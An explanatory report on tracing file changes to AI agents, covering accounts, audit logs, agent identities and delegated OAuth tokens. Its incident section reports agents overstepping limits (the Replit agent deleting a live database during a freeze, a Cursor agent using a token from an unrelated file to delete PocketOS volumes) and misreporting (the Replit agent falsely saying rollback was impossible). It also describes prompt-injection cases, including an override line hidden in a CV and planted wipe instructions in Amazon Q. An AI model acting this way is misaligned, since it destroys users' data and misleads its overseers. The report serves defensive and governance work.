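# Attributing file changes to AI agents: identity, activity records and reversal

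## Why file records do not show which agent acted

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations now use agents to find, edit, rename and delete files on shared drives and in code folders, work that people used to do by hand. When a file disappears, an administrator normally looks up the account that deleted it. With agents, that account often belongs to an employee who did not delete the file herself, or is shared by a dozen programs. Attribution means tying a change to the agent that made it, the particular execution in which it did so, and the person it acted for, a need that arose after ordinary file records were designed.

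Organisations often run agents without giving them their own identity. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31% ran them under a human user's identity, and 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because many organisations use several arrangements at once. Only 32% could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The executive summary omits "very" and describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish the two "clearly", which makes the result look worse than it was.

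Yet 69% of the same respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or to whoever started it, though 44% agreed only "somewhat". Both answers may be true, because a team can search an agent's conversation history for the request behind an action even when the account name in the log doesn't help. But the survey collected opinions and didn't test whether respondents could perform such a trace. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, also paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the percentages are best read as a rough picture of practice.

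### How an agent reaches a file

The model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes it instructions, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges that many of these terms have no agreed definition. Some people use "harness" for everything in an agent except the model.

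Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. A tool call is one request to act, such as reading a file or running a command.
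3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of another call.

A single request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex has a shell tool, for which the model supplies a command and a working folder. The harness then starts a new process on the user's machine to run the command. In Bolin's example, the command prints the contents of a file. A command that deletes the file would run the same way, if the harness and the system allow it. Each call has an identifier, which the harness uses to match the call with its output. The identifier is part of the conversation between the harness and the model, and the command can run without it.

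A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and it has its own identifier. During a run, an agent may start a sub-agent, which is another agent that does part of the task. According to Hugging Face, a sub-agent has its own model and instructions, reasons independently and returns a result, and it can call further sub-agents. The calling agent does not need details of how the sub-agent worked. One instruction can therefore lead several agents to change files.

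### Accounts, processes and permissions

An operating system makes decisions about files based on processes and accounts, concepts that predate AI agents. A process is a running program, and an account is the identity it runs under. Security engineers call the identity that an access-control system checks and records a principal, whether it belongs to a person, a service or an agent. On an ordinary computer, the principal is the account.

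On Linux, every process has a numeric user ID and one or more group IDs, and every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. The bits are divided into three sets, each covering reading, writing and executing. According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the first set applies when the process's user ID matches that of the file's owner. Otherwise, the second set applies if the group matches, and the third applies to everyone else. The check compares numeric IDs, so the program's purpose does not affect the result.

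Windows makes the same kind of decision using longer lists. Microsoft's *Parts of the Access Control Model* describes two parts, access tokens and security descriptors. An access token contains the logged-on user's account, groups and privileges. A security descriptor belongs to the file or other object and contains the information that protects it, including a list of what particular accounts and groups may do. When a process tries to open the file, Windows compares the token with the descriptor.

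By default, a new process gets its identity from the process that started it. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* states that a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Suppose that an employee logs in and starts a harness. The model requests a command, so the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a program that deletes files. The harness, shell and program all have her user ID. When the program reaches a file that she owns, the system matches the program's user ID to the file owner's and applies her permissions. Windows uses a different mechanism with the same result. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that the system produces a token when a user logs on, and that every process executed on her behalf has a copy of it.

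So the records show the agent's actions under her name, and the agent has the same permissions she does. If she can open the payroll spreadsheets, an agent she started to tidy a folder of drafts can open them too, unless something else restricts it. In Baron's survey, 23% of organisations determined an agent's access mainly by the permissions of the person making the request, while 18% relied on the agent's own permissions.

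Agents can run under separate user identities, but someone has to set that up. A sufficiently privileged Linux program can switch to a different user ID, and Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of isolated sessions in which agents work under their own accounts.

### What the records contain

The simplest record of a change is the file's own metadata. The manual pages of Debian, a Linux distribution, describe one timestamp for the last change to a file's contents and another for the last change to its status, such as its ownership or permissions. Each holds only the latest time, so the next edit by anyone overwrites it. The owner field identifies who owns the file, who may not be the one who last wrote to it. Deleting the file removes all of this metadata and leaves only a new modification time on its folder, which also changes when a file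 is created.

An audit log is better because it records who did what to which object and when. Windows writes entry 4663 when a process uses a right on a file, rather than just requests it, but only if an administrator has turned on auditing for that file and that kind of access. Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object* gives a sample entry from September 2015, in which the account "dadmin" used the rights to write and append to a text file in a documents folder. The program was Notepad, and the entry includes its full path, its process ID and a logon ID that links the action to a particular sign-in.

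For a person at a keyboard that is a good record. For an agent it has gaps:

- There is no field for an agent, a run or an instruction. The account field would contain the name of the employee whose token the process carried.
- The program field would contain whichever program touched the file. If an agent deletes files through a command shell, the entry has the path of that shell, just as it would if the employee had typed the command.
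- The process ID identifies a process only while that process is active. An investigator can match it with a separate entry for the creation of the process, and may get from there to the harness. If the harness runs several sub-agents inside one process, they all share the number.
- The access field shows that the process used its right to write. It does not contain the old text or the new.

These gaps are worse where agents work under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person and which several programs often share. With an employee's account, there is at least one person to ask, who may remember what she requested and may still have the conversation open. A shared account could lead back to anyone whose software uses it. If two departments run their agents under the same account, both sets of actions appear under one name, and neither the account nor the permissions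 distinguish them.

*The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) uses its title to mean the gap between what an agent did and an organisation's ability to prove who authorised it and what it was permitted to do. Kolhe argues that an employee can be interviewed six months later, but an agent acts and shuts down, and if nobody gave it an identity or recorded its activity while it ran, "the evidence is gone permanently". That is somewhat too strong for files, since backups and earlier versions may remain after the agent shuts down. Kolhe also works for Okta, which sells identity products for agents, and the four legal cases he cites concern what chatbots told people or how a chatbot company handled personal data, not changes to files. His point about short-lived programs still holds, because process IDs and conversation histories are easy to keep at the time and hard to reconstruct afterwards.

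### Misread instructions and planted ones

An agent can damage files by misunderstanding what its user wanted. For example, "old drafts" might mean files with "draft" in the name, files that nobody has opened for a year, or earlier versions of finished documents. A colleague would probably ask which was meant, but an agent may choose one meaning and act on it several hundred times before anyone looks. There are recorded cases of agents destroying data because of a wrong assumption.

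An outsider's text can also cause the damage. Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that an agent reads as an instruction, though its user never gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that instructs a model to score a CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given an order to a system he has no access to. Security people call this type indirect prompt injection, and it is the type that matters most for an agent working through a shared folder, where many people have written the files.

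David C's title compares the attack with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the supplied text so that the database can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's CV as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C thinks such measures may never stop attacks altogether. He offers this as a judgement about how present models work. Even if it does not hold for future models, the designer of a system should assume that an attack will sometimes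 succeed. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If the agent has a shell tool and an employee's full rights, that includes close to everything the employee can reach.

An agent that misreads an instruction and one that follows a planted instruction can leave identical entries in a file log, with the same account deleting the same files. The two cases call for different responses. After a misunderstanding, someone rewords the request or limits the agent's access. After an injection, the hostile text may still be in the folder, and restoring the files and restarting the agent could repeat the damage. Other agents may also have read the text. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the user asked and what the agent read before it acted, and the entries described above contain neither.

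### Three questions after a loss

Anyone dealing with damaged files therefore has three questions to answer. Which agent did it? What exactly changed? Can someone put it back?

Identifying the agent requires identifying the run and, where there were several sub-agents, the one that acted, then tracing the action back to the person and the instruction behind it. Establishing what changed requires the files' names, locations and contents before and after, not just a count of deletions. Reversing the changes depends on whether a copy of the earlier state exists and on what other people have since done to the same files, because simply restoring the old state would destroy their work.

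*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for comments until April 2026 on how access systems can distinguish agents from humans. It also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny, and how to limit the effects of a prompt injection after it happens. The draft names existing standards that might help but leaves these questions open.

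### An invented example: Ana, Ben and the shared folder

In this invented example, Ana and Ben share a folder of 12,000 files at work. At 14:02 Ana asks an agent running under her account to clear out the old drafts. The agent starts two sub-agents, which have deleted 340 files and moved 60 others by 14:09.

Nobody notices the loss until 16:00. By then Ben, who does not know about the clean-up, has edited 5 of the moved files and saved 3 new files under the names of deleted ones. An administrator opens the folder's audit log, which shows 400 actions by "ana".

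## Recorded cases of agents damaging data

Ana's folder is an invented example, but users have described real losses of this kind since 2025. Four cases have enough published detail to compare. The useful facts in each are the instruction the agent was given, the credential it used, the permission that allowed the action, what the records showed afterwards, and how much of the data anyone recovered. The published accounts are incomplete, particularly about credentials.

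### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build software by talking to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days using the site to build an app around a database of business contacts. The agent then deleted the live database. SaaStr reports that 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records were lost.

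Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, and SaaStr counted eleven separate warnings in capital letters. It is less clear what he asked for just before the deletion because, as the news site The Stack pointed out, he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The Stack also thought "production", the usual word for a system in live use, was a rather grand term for a project Lemkin had built quickly to test the tool.

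Lemkin's only protection was the freeze, which was an instruction in a conversation, and no technical control enforced it. At the time, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it while working on the app. SaaStr describes this access but doesn't say which login the agent used. Lemkin had assumed that the test database was separate, so he didn't know that the agent could reach the live records.

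Much of the public evidence about the deletion comes from that conversation. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands. The agent also incorrectly told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, a rollback included database changes.

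Lemkin recovered the data, manually according to Fortune. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesman Patrick Purvis credited the company's checkpoints (saved states of the project). Both may be describing the same operation, since users could start a rollback themselves. Purvis said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim that restoring the data was impossible, and that Replit now makes it search the company's documentation. According to SaaStr, the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. An agent's account of its own actions is also weak evidence, because the model can generate a confident answer without checking anything.

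Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's documentation from July 2026, the agent edits the development database rather than the live one. When the user publishes the app, any changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables and columns, are also made to the live database. A user who publishes without checking could therefore still delete live data.

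### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder described the deletion on X the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

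The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage much like a disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

To make the request, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password when it sends requests to a service, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

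Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. This token covered the whole account, and he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent away from the live data. But none of the restrictions he lists limits which operations a token can perform, so Crane's complaint on that point stands. A token created to manage the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database.

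At the time, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them on its website, in case the customer wanted them back (soft delete). Its API deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation. Cursor's instructions to the agent prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, unless the user requested them. The agent cited this rule afterwards. Crane described system prompts as advisory and said they don't enforce rules.

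The request that Abdelwahab published has a place for the token, a delete command and the volume's identifier, but no field for an agent or a run. Railway's API handled it like a request from any of the customer's scripts. Crane linked the request to the agent by asking the agent for an explanation. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. Railway accepts that the agent sent the request, so there is little doubt about that. The agent's stated reasons deserve more caution, because it wrote them afterwards in answer to a question.

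In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security vendor Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal rights and its own audit trail. In the PocketOS case, these measures would have helped only if the agent's account had been unable to read the file containing the token. Once the agent had the token, Railway received PocketOS's credential, whichever account the agent ran under.

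Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they made contact, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then well over 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable although they still existed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and mentions no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

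On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it would also delay deletions through the API by 48 hours. It has delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway had known about the difference between its website and its API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Not every customer could therefore count on recovering their data as PocketOS did.

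The longer window does not guarantee a smooth recovery either. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a customer who had accidentally deleted a development volume. In July 2026 the customer attached it to a service again but could not read its contents. This is a single case, and the customer may have followed the wrong procedure, but it is better to learn the procedure before a loss starts the 48-hour window.

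### A developer's 48,218 files, September 2026

The evidence for this case is thinner because it comes from one developer, who described the case in a Reddit post that he later deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* retells his story, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* takes it from TechRadar.

He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well. One job was to rebuild a mirror, a second copy of the project for testing. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script.

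The mirror contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent's script protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them, so it followed the links into the live project and deleted what it found there. A rule that confines an agent to one folder can fail in the same way if the software does not check where links lead.

The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar excludes 7,332 that belonged to the old copy, leaving 48,218 that the developer wanted to keep. The script deleted about 540 files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to save many of them.

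The articles do not identify which credential the agent used. Coding agents usually run under the developer's own login, so this one probably did too. The developer had permission to delete files in both the mirror and the live project.

The agent reported the damage itself, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something". By the developer's account, it neither falsely played down the damage nor falsely called it hopeless, unlike the Replit agent. But no independent log of the deletions is known, so nobody else can check the count or the sequence of events.

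He recovered nothing. Git stores a project's history in a folder inside the project, and the script had damaged that folder too. He acknowledged that he had not been properly using GitHub, where he could have kept a copy that the script could not have damaged. PocketOS had the same weakness because its backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect, but Railway held further copies elsewhere.

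### Planted instructions in Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent that programmers can install as an editor extension. In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions into the extension's public source code, telling the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon distributed these instructions to users in version 1.84.0. This was a prompt injection delivered through a software update, which most users trust more than a document from a stranger.

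The outsider exploited an access token in Amazon's build system that had more rights than it needed. The agent would have acted with the login of whoever had installed the extension and any cloud credentials available on that person's machine. Amazon Web Services stated in a security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0 of the extension.

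The source code's public history preserved the hostile text, so investigators could see exactly what the agent would have read. The case was a near miss, though. It shows that a destructive instruction can reach users through an official release, but it doesn't establish how many agents would have obeyed it.

Most known data losses from agents involved no attacker. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* criticises security classifications for assuming one, although the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, includes the Replit case. A few supposed accidents may still have been attacks, because attackers have reasons to stay hidden and file logs do not distinguish between the two causes.

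### Office files

These cases all come from software development. Public accounts of damage to ordinary documents are mainly brief reports by individual users. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) includes one user's report that Claude Code deleted much of his Windows C: drive, including user profiles and project files, during a session he had left unattended for about 40 minutes. Crane mentions another person who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, applications and personal data. That request is close to Ana's, but there is too little detail to establish which credential the agent used or whether the files were recovered.

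IT Brew describes an agent that handles records at a cleaning company. Employees upload forms when they finish a job, and the agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect someone's pay. CJ Combs, the consultant who helped set up the agent, added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary area and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. The second agent was a precaution, and IT Brew reports no loss that prompted it.

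Office cases are probably scarce partly because of where people report problems. Programmers discuss failures on GitHub and Reddit, where journalists and researchers find them, while an employee with a missing spreadsheet is more likely to call the IT department.

### What the counts can show

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data-security products. They collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases. In 188 of them, by their account, an AI system harmed an organisation directly with no outside attacker involved.

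The figure of 188 is hard to interpret. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article does not explain why the total exceeds 188. A post by Cyera on a developers' site describes the 188 as the cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion from the absence of an attacker. The categories also cover far more than damaged files, including stranded robotaxis and a trading agent that lost money. The most relevant group is deletion and destruction of code, with 65 incidents, most of them caused by coding agents.

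In their PocketOS entry, Halamish and Tokarev write that some recent data was permanently lost. Their article appeared on 28 May, a month after Crane and Railway, the parties involved, had both announced the recovery. Early reports of a disaster spread widely, and the later correction evidently did not reach everyone who compiles such incidents.

Independent collections have other limits. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit case as incident 1152 and groups five reports under it, which avoids counting one event five times. But the database can include only events that somebody has reported. The OECD's monitor publishes AI-generated summaries of incidents in the news. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", which reflects the first reports. Another entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause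 Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), treats a general article about agents and cyberattacks as an incident. The monitor's totals therefore partly measure news coverage. Cyera used both databases as sources, so agreement between the three collections would not be independent confirmation.

None of these collections can be used to calculate how often agents damage data. That would require the total number of runs in a period and the number that caused damage, but the collections leave out harmless runs and miss many damaging ones. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the cases, because organisations often have no reason to disclose a loss and sometimes fail to notice one.

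The paper found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which it attributes to the spread of coding agents. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that each run became riskier. If the number of runs rose as fast as the number of reports, the risk per run stayed the same. Greater press interest after a few famous cases could also have increased the count.

Surveys can include organisations whose incidents never made the news. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents reported at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year. This supports the view that trouble with agents is common among organisations that use them. The figure does not measure how likely an agent is to delete data on a given run, because it counts respondents rather than runs and the incidents may not have involved damaged files.

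### The four cases side by side

The entries for credentials include one inference, since the articles about the 48,218 files do not name the login.

| Case | Instruction | Credential | What let the action through | Records afterwards | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Change nothing during a freeze; exact prompts unpublished | The agent's direct database access; login not named | One database for testing and live use; no technical freeze | Conversation with the agent, including its false claim about rollback | Data restored; accounts differ on whether Lemkin or Replit's checkpoints did it |
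| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine task in staging; no request to delete | API token from an unrelated file, valid for the whole account | Immediate deletion through the API, without confirmation | API request with no field for an agent; the agent's later explanation | Railway restored the data about two days later |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Rebuild a test mirror | Probably the developer's own login | Rights over both mirror and live files; script followed junctions | The agent's own message; no independent log known | None; the deletion damaged the Git history too |
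| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Planted text ordering deletion of files and cloud resources | Over-powerful build token for the outsider; the user's login for the agent | Amazon released the altered code; a syntax error stopped it | Hostile text in the public source history | Nothing to restore, according to Amazon |

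## Giving each agent an identity of its own

In the PocketOS case, Railway received a valid token and could not tell that an agent had sent it. If the agent had used a credential of its own, Railway could have recorded the agent's name. Organisations can issue such credentials today, but they first need to know which agents they have.

### Finding the agents already in use

A sales team may build agents in Salesforce and a data team in Databricks, while programmers run coding agents on their own computers. Each platform has its own list of agents. Agent 365, a service Microsoft launched in May 2026, is meant to combine these lists. According to *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026), an administrator connects a supported platform once, and the service copies its agents into a common register with their owners, origins and tools. Microsoft, which sells the service, reports that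 customers had registered more than 50 million agents by November, but this figure doesn't measure how many agents went unregistered.

The search is harder on employees' computers. Microsoft announced in May that Agent 365 would also discover agents running locally on Windows, beginning with OpenClaw. In November, Intune, Microsoft's software for managing company devices, gained a way to act on such discoveries (Microsoft, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Microsoft Ignite*). An administrator lists the agents that the company forbids, and Intune marks any Windows computer running one of them as noncompliant. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, can then block that computer from company data. Burgerhout (2026) points out in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that companies already use the same mechanism to block computers with outdated operating systems or missing encryption. The feature for agents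 was still in preview, meaning customers could try it before its general release.

Intune identifies a forbidden program by its MSI product code, which belongs to one kind of Windows installer, so a list of these codes will miss programs that arrive some other way. Programmers often install coding agents with a package manager, and a short script that sends requests to a model needs no installation at all. Other detection tools may catch some of these. Intune also can't inspect an employee's unmanaged private laptop, or an agent on an outside website that the employee has given access to the company's drive. Administrators can look for such websites in the drive's own list of connected applications.

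Unapproved use is probably common. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of 1,250 professionals at companies with revenue above $500 million had used AI tools against company policy. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, ran the survey and asked about AI tools in general, so the share who had run an agent on company files may be much lower.

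A complete list of installed agents does not show who starts them. IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* (2026) summarises an attack described in Microsoft's annual security report. In August 2025, malware hidden in packages for Nx, a programming tool, searched victims' computers for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q CLI, all of which could have been on an approved list. It started any agent it found with permissive settings and used it to look for passwords and keys. The attackers obtained about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

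It therefore also helps to start from the credentials. An administrator can list the service accounts, API tokens and connected applications that can change files, then find out which program uses each and who is responsible for it. This might have drawn attention to the token Crane had created for managing web addresses before an agent found it.

### What a log can prove with each kind of identity

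There are five main ways to identify an agent when it accesses a file. For each, the table shows what a log could contain for one of the 340 deletions in Ana's folder, if the system storing the files checks that kind of identity.

| Identity | Name in the log | What the entry can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | ana | A program with Ana's rights deleted the file | Whether Ana or an agent did it |
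| Shared service account | svc-files | A program with access to the shared account did it | Which program, and for whom |
| Separate operating-system account | agent-tidy | A process under the agent's account did it | Who asked, and in which run |
| SPIFFE workload identity | example.com/agents/tidy | A program that had passed the issuer's checks did it | Who asked, and usually which run |
| Delegated token | ana, through agent-tidy | The issuer had allowed this agent to act for Ana | Whether Ana wanted this deletion |

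The two weakest arrangements are also common, according to the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Aembit sponsored. Sometimes an intermediate program obscures which agent acted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and IT-Administrator reports that programmers often build MCP servers quickly with AI help. Some of these servers reach sensitive data with the developer's own credentials and don't properly check who is calling. The data source's records would then contain the developer's name, whichever agent made the request.

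For files on an ordinary computer, the simplest improvement is to give each agent a separate operating-system account, because the system already records accounts. But if several employees use the same agent, the log does not show which of them asked for a change. An administrator can create an account for each pair of agent and employee, such as "tidy-ana", but then has many more accounts to manage.

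SPIFFE stands for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Booth and colleagues describe it as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running programs or services. SPIRE is software that puts it into practice, in roughly these steps:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the properties that a process must have to receive it, such as a particular user ID or program path.
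2. When the agent starts, it asks SPIRE for an identity. SPIRE gets the process's properties from the operating system and compares them with the registered ones.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate containing the name, together with a private key.
4. The agent presents the certificate to a file service and proves that it holds the key. The service can then record the name.

The agent needs no permanent password, so another agent can't find one in an unrelated file. The name is only as specific as the registered properties, though. If ten agents run in the same harness under the same user ID, SPIRE may be unable to distinguish them. Ordinary file systems also don't check SPIFFE names, so a deletion on Ana's laptop would still appear under an operating-system account. SPIFFE is more useful for files that agents reach through a network service.

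### A delegated token, decoded

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without the user's password. Booth and colleagues note that MCP uses OAuth as its main method for authorising agents. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, defines a token with separate fields for the user and the agent.

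The agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server. One represents Ana and the other represents the agent. The server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for her, and issues a new token. Decoded, the new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "files.example.com",
  "iat": 1796133720,
  "exp": 1796134620,
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
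  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-tidy"
  }
}
```

The first "sub" field identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field identifies the actor, the agent itself. The server named in the "iss" field issued the token for the service named in the "aud" field. The "iat" and "exp" fields show when the token was issued and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:02 and 14:17 UTC on 1 December 2026.

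Suppose that the agent now starts a sub-agent. The sub-agent can exchange the token above, along with one of its own, for a new token with these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tidy-worker-2",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-tidy"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the sub-agent currently working, and the inner actor is the agent that called it. RFC 8693 treats inner actors as information only, so a file service that follows it decides based on the subject and the outer actor. A rule against deletions by "agent-tidy" would therefore not stop its sub-agent "tidy-worker-2". The authorisation server has to apply such a rule when it issues the second token.

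The chain also includes a sub-agent only if that sub-agent makes an exchange. A harness can give one token to two sub-agents in the same process, and the file service would then record the same actor for both. The standard also allows impersonation, in which a server issues a token with Ana as the subject and no actor. The resulting log entry would be no better than one from her own account. Anyone judging a product should ask to see a decoded token, because a product that "supports token exchange" may issue tokens with or without an actor.

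The authorisation server signs the token, so a service can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it. But anyone who obtains a copy of an ordinary bearer token can use it, as happened with PocketOS. Some OAuth extensions tie a token to a private key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. None of this establishes that Ana wanted a particular file deleted. If planted text in the folder misleads the agent, the token still has her name in the subject field.

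### Four levels of identification

"The agent" can mean a product, a particular installation of it, or one execution. An investigator may need all of these levels:

- The product and model version help to find other agents with the same fault. After Amazon released the altered version 1.84.0 of its Q extension, customers needed to know which machines had it. A vendor may also change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the harness should record the exact model at every run.
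- The deployed agent is one configuration of a product, with its own instructions, tools, permissions and human owner. Two departments may use the same product for quite different jobs.
- The run connects a change to one instruction. Without it, an administrator can establish that the tidying agent deleted a file, but not whether it did so for Ana at 14:02 or for someone else the next day.
- The sub-agent identifies which part of the run made the change. This helps when one sub-agent has read a planted instruction and the other has not.

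Booth and colleagues ask whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only for a task. Both seem useful, at different levels. The deployed agent is the natural principal, because it keeps an owner and a set of permissions for months. Runs and sub-agents need temporary identifiers linked to that principal. The harness can put these in the log, or the authorisation server can add them to a token. RFC 8693 has no field specifically for a run, so an organisation would have to define one.

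### Issue, expiry and revocation

Companies need to approve agents' identities and close them when they are no longer needed, as they do with employees' accounts, but there may be far more agents and some last only for an afternoon. The approval should name an owner, since otherwise nobody will know later whether the agent is still in use. Gerke, in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, describes an Entra feature, in public preview in November 2026, that automates creating, adjusting and removing agent identities. For organisations with several identity systems, Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across them.

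Ana's token above expires after 15 minutes. A longer run has to request new tokens, and at each request the authorisation server can check that Ana still works there and that the agent still has approval. A short expiry also limits the damage if a token is stolen. It limits how long a token keeps working after an administrator revokes it, too, because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time.

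Revoking an agent's access is too slow to stop most mass deletions, which an agent can finish in seconds or minutes, but is more useful for preventing a second incident. On a local computer, the administrator also has to stop the agent's processes, because disabling an account does not end programs already running under it.

Deleting an agent's account can make old records misleading or hard to interpret. Linux stores a file's owner as a number, and an administrator who deletes one agent's account may later give its number to another. The new agent would then appear to own the old agent's files. Windows does not reuse account identifiers, but it may be unable to match a deleted account's identifier to a name. It is safer to disable a retired agent's account, or at least to keep a permanent list of which agent held each identifier and when.

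### Windows: accounts, sessions and process containers

Microsoft began testing separate Windows accounts for agents in late 2025. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting is off by default, only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Each agent gets its own account with its own folder permissions and works in an "agent workspace". In this preview, the workspace was a separate Windows session where the agent could operate programs while the user kept working.

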